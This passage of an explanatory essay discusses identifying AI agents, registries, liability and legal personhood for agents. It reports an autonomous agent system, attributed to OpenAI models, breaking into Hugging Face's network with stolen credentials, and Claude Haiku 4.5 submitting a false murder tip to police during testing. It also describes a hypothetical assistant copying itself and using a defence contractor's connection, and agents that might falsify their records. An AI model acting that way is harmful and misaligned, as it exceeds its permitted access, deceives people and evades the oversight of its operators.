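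They nonetheless call these efforts "early-stage" and say that the infrastructure to identify and track today's agents is still missing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the same month, adds that tools for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour are less mature. So the technical parts of the August design may need no new law. But a technical standard can't by itself settle who may run a registry, how carefully it must check a principal's identity, or when it must open its records.

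### Privacy, and proving one is human

A PPID hides Ruiz from the café, but not from the registry. Any database that links agents to people would attract hackers, and a government could demand access to it. An agent's activity, such as the times it was active, can also identify its user without a name. An agent that runs for years would reveal a lot about what its user likes. Chan and colleagues worry that advertisers and political campaigns would learn to recognise such agents and try to influence them.

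Because of these risks, in 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended only limited trials. The trials would focus on services where agents could do the most damage, such as those for making large payments or contacting people, and agents without IDs could still use these services. Their 2025 paper adds that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, so tying agents to named people may not suit every use.

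Identifying agents would also inconvenience people who don't use them. A website that treats agents differently has to tell them apart from people, and anyone it mistakes for an agent must prove they are human. This will happen more often as agents get better at imitating human behaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how fast any visitor without an ID can use a service, which seems the least intrusive option. Most people would never reach the limit, and nobody would have to prove they are human.

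### How long to keep an agent's record

Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist permanently. Economists have long known that records help strangers cooperate, because others can see and punish bad behaviour. But permanent records can also lead everyone to deal with a few agents that have long, favourable histories, and shut out newcomers that may be just as good.

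Agents might also erase or falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Harry Pei in which participants can manipulate their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if participants are long-lived, but can sometimes survive if their lifespans are of medium length. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to trade their records, which could let a dishonest operator buy a good reputation.

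A registry could keep the link between an agent and its principal for as long as anyone can still sue, and delete minor complaints about the agent much sooner. American law generally gives a buyer four years to sue over a sale of goods, so if the registry deleted Ruiz's name when her agent shut down, the café would have no one to sue.

### Rewarding registration

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, tries to make operators want to register. He proposes a registry with three levels:

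| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Basic | The agent gets a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system |
| Standard | The agent gets a defined legal status, with legal protections as a reward for registering |
| Full | The operator also posts a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available for claims, and adopts a contract with built-in rules for settling disputes |

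The main reward is limited liability, which protects a business's owners from paying all its debts themselves. Courts could remove this protection from those who abused it. Werbach would run the registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls, and expects its records to help insurers price coverage for agents. Cheaper insurance would attract more operators.

This would help the café more than a PPID would. If Ruiz had posted a $10,000 bond, the café could recover its $6,000 even if she had disappeared or had no money. Werbach argues that the system would sustain itself without government mandates, but a legislature or the courts would have to grant limited liability against strangers, because a blockchain can't. Limited liability would also appeal mostly to businesses with assets to protect. A fraudster who plans to vanish with customers' money has little use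 for it, so Werbach's registry, like the August design, would need compulsory checks to catch the people most determined to hide.

### Two incidents from July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into the company's network. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but still didn't know which model the attacker had used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

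According to the security company Rescana, the intrusion began on July 11, and OpenAI found supporting evidence on July 18 and 19, after Hugging Face had gone public. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which sources said OpenAI failed to notice for a week. The public attribution came from OpenAI, the company responsible, and a malicious operator would not have provided it.

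An agent ID check at Hugging Face's own login would not have helped, because the agents got in with stolen credentials. Hugging Face reported that the attack ran through many short-lived computing environments and was coordinated through public services. If the companies hosting these environments and services had required a registered ID before granting access, investigators might have been able to get the ID from them and use the registry to identify the principal. This assumes the agents would not have stolen an ID as well.

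In the other case, which involved no attempt to hide, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested on July 18 on making up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site, it submitted a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted.

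Hadfield's Fortune proposal would probably not have covered this, because filling in a tip form is not a transaction. Under the August design, the police could have asked for an ID, but they had good reason not to, since requiring one could deter frightened witnesses. A tip with Anthropic's name on it would still have gone unread in the spam records.

An ID could still have helped if the agent had attached it without being asked and the site had reported the spam automatically. Chan and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which services use an agent's ID to report problems to the company running it. Anthropic could then have heard about the false tip the same day.

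## Who answers in court for an agent

Once the café has Ruiz's name, it can sue her, but the court may decide that she owes it nothing. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways for the law to deal with this. It could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered principal who is legally responsible for everything the agent does. Or it could give the agent legal personhood, so that it could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, as a company can.

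### When the principal answers

The law already holds people to much of what their software does. Nearly every American state has adopted a model statute under which software can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and the tribunal rejected that argument.

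That chatbot did a narrow job badly. Hadfield and Koh are more concerned about agents that do things their principals neither foresaw nor could have prevented, because the law seldom holds anyone liable for such acts. A negligence claim usually fails if a reasonable person would not have foreseen the harm. Even strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, has exceptions for cases where consumers misuse a product in unforeseeable ways. If Ruiz told her agent only to raise profits and it began selling forged fire-safety certificates with the chairs, she could argue that nobody would have expected it. Principals can make this argument more often when their instructions are more general.

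Courts also limit a principal's liability to acts within the agent's authority. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has allowed, and apparent authority to do what the principal has led the other party to believe is allowed. Ruiz's registry profile permits orders of up to $10,000. If her agent accepted one for $30,000, it would exceed its actual authority, and a café that could have checked the limit would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the order was allowed. A registry that discloses limits can therefore help a principal escape liability as well as help a claimant find the principal.

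Hadfield and Koh doubt that users will be able to reliably control their agents, and conclude that new liability and agency rules may be necessary. A rule making principals liable for everything their agents do would remove both defences, but some principals would have to pay for harm they could not have prevented. Such a rule is easier to justify for debts than for accidents, because anyone who uses an agent to trade knows that it will incur debts and can limit its budget.

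### When the agent answers

Personhood would do little for a creditor if the agent owned nothing. Hadfield and Koh say personhood would "clearly" require rules that make agents hold assets in their own names, which a court could seize to pay damages.

Hadfield has never firmly committed to legal personhood for agents in the texts that discuss it. Her 2024 Fortune commentary compared the legal boundary around an agent with the one around a company. The 2025 chapter calls personhood only "a second possible route". The public register in her PNAS article could work with either approach.

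Hadfield and colleagues are more doubtful about legal personhood in their August 2026 article. They see some benefits, since businesses may refuse to deal with an agent they can't sue, and a legal person can have duties, such as paying tax. They add that legislators could grant agents only some of the rights and duties of a person. But they say it isn't clear that personhood is necessary for accountability or that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because existing tort, property and company law may be enough.

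### What a supplier could recover

A rough formula, which is an illustration and comes from none of the works discussed here, shows what these choices would mean for a creditor:

*expected recovery = chance of identifying the defendant × chance that the defendant is liable × the smaller of the loss and the reachable assets*

Suppose an agent owes a supplier $250,000 but holds only $40,000, and its owner is rich. The percentages in the table are guesses. They assume that a register gives the supplier a 90% chance of identifying the defendant, and that a negligence claim against the owner has a 30% chance of succeeding.

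| Rule | Identified | Liable | Smaller of loss and reachable assets | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict owner liability | 90% | 100% | $250,000 | $225,000 |
| Negligence by the owner | 90% | 30% | $250,000 | $67,500 |
| Bare personhood | 90% | 100% | $40,000 | $36,000 |
| Personhood with $200,000 of insurance | 90% | 100% | $240,000 | $216,000 |

Without a register, the chance of identifying the defendant might be 30%, and every figure in the last column would fall by two-thirds. The supplier does better under negligence than under bare personhood if the negligence claim has more than a 16% chance of success. Its chance may be lower than that, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence. For a debt of $30,000, bare personhood would be as good for the supplier as strict liability, since the agent could pay in full.

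Insurance accounts for the whole difference between the last two rows. Ordinary liability policies don't usually pay a business's unpaid bills, so the agent would need something closer to the surety bond in Werbach's registry. The same bond would work without personhood. If the owner were poor and had only the agent's $40,000, strict liability would be worth $36,000 to the supplier. A $200,000 bond would raise that to $216,000. So whether the supplier gets paid depends mainly on how much money somebody has set aside, while personhood mainly affects whether a rich owner must pay the rest.

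### Thin and thick identity

The strongest argument for personhood is about deterrence more than compensation. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity (knowing which human is behind an act) from "thick" identity (knowing which AI actor did it).

In one hypothetical case, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which work with AI models from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the route. Thin identity would lead investigators to a person, who might be this user or another company's customer. Thick identity would let them determine whether the assistant and its copies were one actor or 18.

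Arbel and colleagues think the law needs to hold both the human and the AI agent liable, because the human may be abroad, dead or bankrupt, and even a careful human can't supervise every decision. If a Walmart employee kills people, the law punishes the employee, who could have prevented the killings by not committing them, rather than relying on a suit against Walmart. They argue that AI agents, like people, change course when an action would set back their goals, whether or not they are conscious, so a penalty that takes away an agent's resources should influence it.

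However, the penalty has to fall on the right actor. In another of their examples, Anna always takes the blame for her identical twin, Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna deters nobody. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess and give her money to Betty, so the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair of twins, and nobody can yet tell which by inspecting the model.

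The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Its owners would have to disclose who they are and publicly record any change of ownership, which would supply thin identity. An AI manager would hold a secret cryptographic key, and the law would treat anything signed with that key as the A-corp's own act. The manager could give other AIs narrower permissions, for example to spend up to $100, and a bank would check each signature against a national registry before moving any money.

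This would settle the dispute over authority that Ruiz could raise against the café. An order beyond the AI's permission would fail the check, and the A-corp could not disown one that passed. But an agent that acts without a key leaves no such record, so Arbel and colleagues want the law to eventually require registration and penalise businesses that don't check.

### Would A-corps organise themselves?

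Thick identity is harder to supply, and Arbel and colleagues rely on markets to do it. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and in their scheme it can own them only through an A-corp. The AI manager therefore has reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Suppose one copy of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other research taxis but not buy tickets. A-corps whose managers share control carelessly will run out of money and close. Those that survive should act like single agents with consistent goals, so the law can penalise each as a unit.

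One weakness of seizing an A-corp's assets is that it deters the manager only if the manager still needs them when the court acts. An agent whose task is to secure a shipment by Friday may lose nothing from a judgment two years later. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but a model that responds to a penalty it is shown may ignore one that is distant and uncertain.

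The human owner can also defeat the incentives. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and wind up the A-corp. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps may prefer to pay the AIs a "salary" by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals. That seems optimistic, because owners could often just replace the model.

Competition does not necessarily favour good behaviour either. An A-corp with perfectly consistent goals can still make its money from undetected fraud. When badly run A-corps fail, their creditors lose money, and an A-corp could commit a single very harmful act before it fails. Arbel and colleagues promise to discuss one-off catastrophes and criminals who switch identities, but their section on objections addresses neither directly. They do argue there that other A-corps, which profit from an orderly market,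 would help to stop one that turned on humans.

The A-corp could still provide thin identity. A registered company with named owners, a verifiable key and a pool of assets would be useful to a supplier even if the AIs inside it never became a coherent agent.

### The case against personhood

Hadfield and colleagues themselves raise the liability-shield objection, which is that owners will use agents to take risks and leave the losses with others. The 1966 American case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* shows how this works with ordinary companies. A taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. Its owner had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, and the state's highest court held that this alone didn't make him personally liable. Software would make such arrangements much cheaper.

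Arbel and colleagues nonetheless favour limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They expect registration and capital costs to discourage owners from creating too many. They also point out that courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay when a company has too little capital or hides a fraud, and that owners would remain liable for their own negligence. If this proved too lenient, they would accept expanding owners' liability or even removing the limit. Starting with compulsory insurance would be safer, because courts pierce the veil only after somebody has gone unpaid.

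Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, objects more broadly that an AI agent would be the first nonhuman legal person to act for itself, perhaps with no human in charge. In her paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she observes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them act through human officeholders, whom a court can question, prosecute and replace.

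She divides agents into those built and used by one company, those whose developer and user are different but known, and those with no identifiable developer or user. She then tests five doctrines: agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five fail for agents that nobody can trace to a responsible party. She argues that personhood alone wouldn't fix this, because the court would have a name for the case but no representative, no assets and no way to stop the agent.

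Her alternative adapts the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and haulage firms. It has six layers:

- registration;
- identification;
- verification;
- financial responsibility;
- traceability throughout the agent's life;
- suspension.

Together, these layers are meant to let officials find a responsible human, make that human pay and stop the agent. The financial layer matters most to the supplier. American haulage firms that carry ordinary freight between states generally need at least $750,000 of liability cover. A similar rule for agents could increase the money available to pay claims without making the agent a legal person.

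Rajagopalan's layers and the A-corp both need a registry and businesses that check it. Both are weak against operators who want to hide, since those operators won't register. They differ over whether a human must run the business or only own it. A-corp owners could be passive investors with no duty to supervise. A legislature could narrow the gap by requiring every A-corp to name a human officer with the power to shut it down.

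The two sides also disagree about whether penalties work on software. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, quotes Rajagopalan's view that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". Pearson also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asks what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Requiring agents to hold capital would give them money to lose. Whether losing it would change an agent's behaviour is an empirical question, and the simulation that Arbel and colleagues built is weak evidence that it would.

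Desai thinks that ordinary software engineering already restrains agents. According to Arbel and colleagues, *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), by Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl, concludes that legal responsibility should therefore stay with humans and the companies that deploy agents. This approach works less well for the untraceable agents in Rajagopalan's last category.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a compromise in which the law recognises that an AI system can act intentionally, but gives it no personhood or moral standing and keeps humans responsible. A court might then treat an agent's deception as deliberate and still order the company behind it to pay.

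The public seems sceptical of personhood too. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of American registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control.

### What legislatures are doing

Argentina has gone furthest towards companies run by AI. On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies". Muñoz (2026) reported in June, in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, that the bill would replace a companies law in force since 1972. It would also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which their members govern through software. The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill before a Senate committee, where it met doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

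*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post by Arbel and colleagues on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes the bill's main terms. Article 14 would require an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company's assets would be available to pay for harm that its AI agents cause. But the bill doesn't provide for digital keys or require the company to disclose its ultimate owners, and Arbel and colleagues call the naming rule "a label, not a leash". The name doesn't help a victim who doesn't know which company's agent caused the harm.

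The bill then stalled. On August 11, Ybarra reported in *Senado* (2026) that the governing party had revived the committee debate despite criticism. Specialists gave the committee conflicting opinions later that month, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). As of August, the bill had not become law.

In July 2026, Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which Hadfield and colleagues describe as similar to Argentina's. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so a new form of company there could spread quickly. The state's corporation law currently requires directors to be human, but the rules for other kinds of company may be less restrictive. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software can already control some business entities under existing law, and Wyoming and Tennessee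 recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs).

Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho's law of July 2022 was the first in the United States to do so. It also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and the environment. Utah followed in 2024 and added land, weather, plants and atmospheric gases to the list. Legislators in both states argued that recognising anything other than *Homo sapiens* as a person would dilute human rights. Taken literally, that argument would also rule out personhood for companies, which both states treat as legal persons.

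AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues that bans on AI personhood could leave nobody liable when an autonomous agent causes harm and no human was at fault. Strict liability for owners would close most of that gap without personhood, provided somebody can find the owner. The bans also may not cover A-corps, because they deny personhood to the AI itself, whereas the legal person in an A-corp is a company with human owners. American states ordinarily recognise one another's companies, so an A-corp formed in Delaware could test whether a ban applies to it by suing a customer in Idaho.
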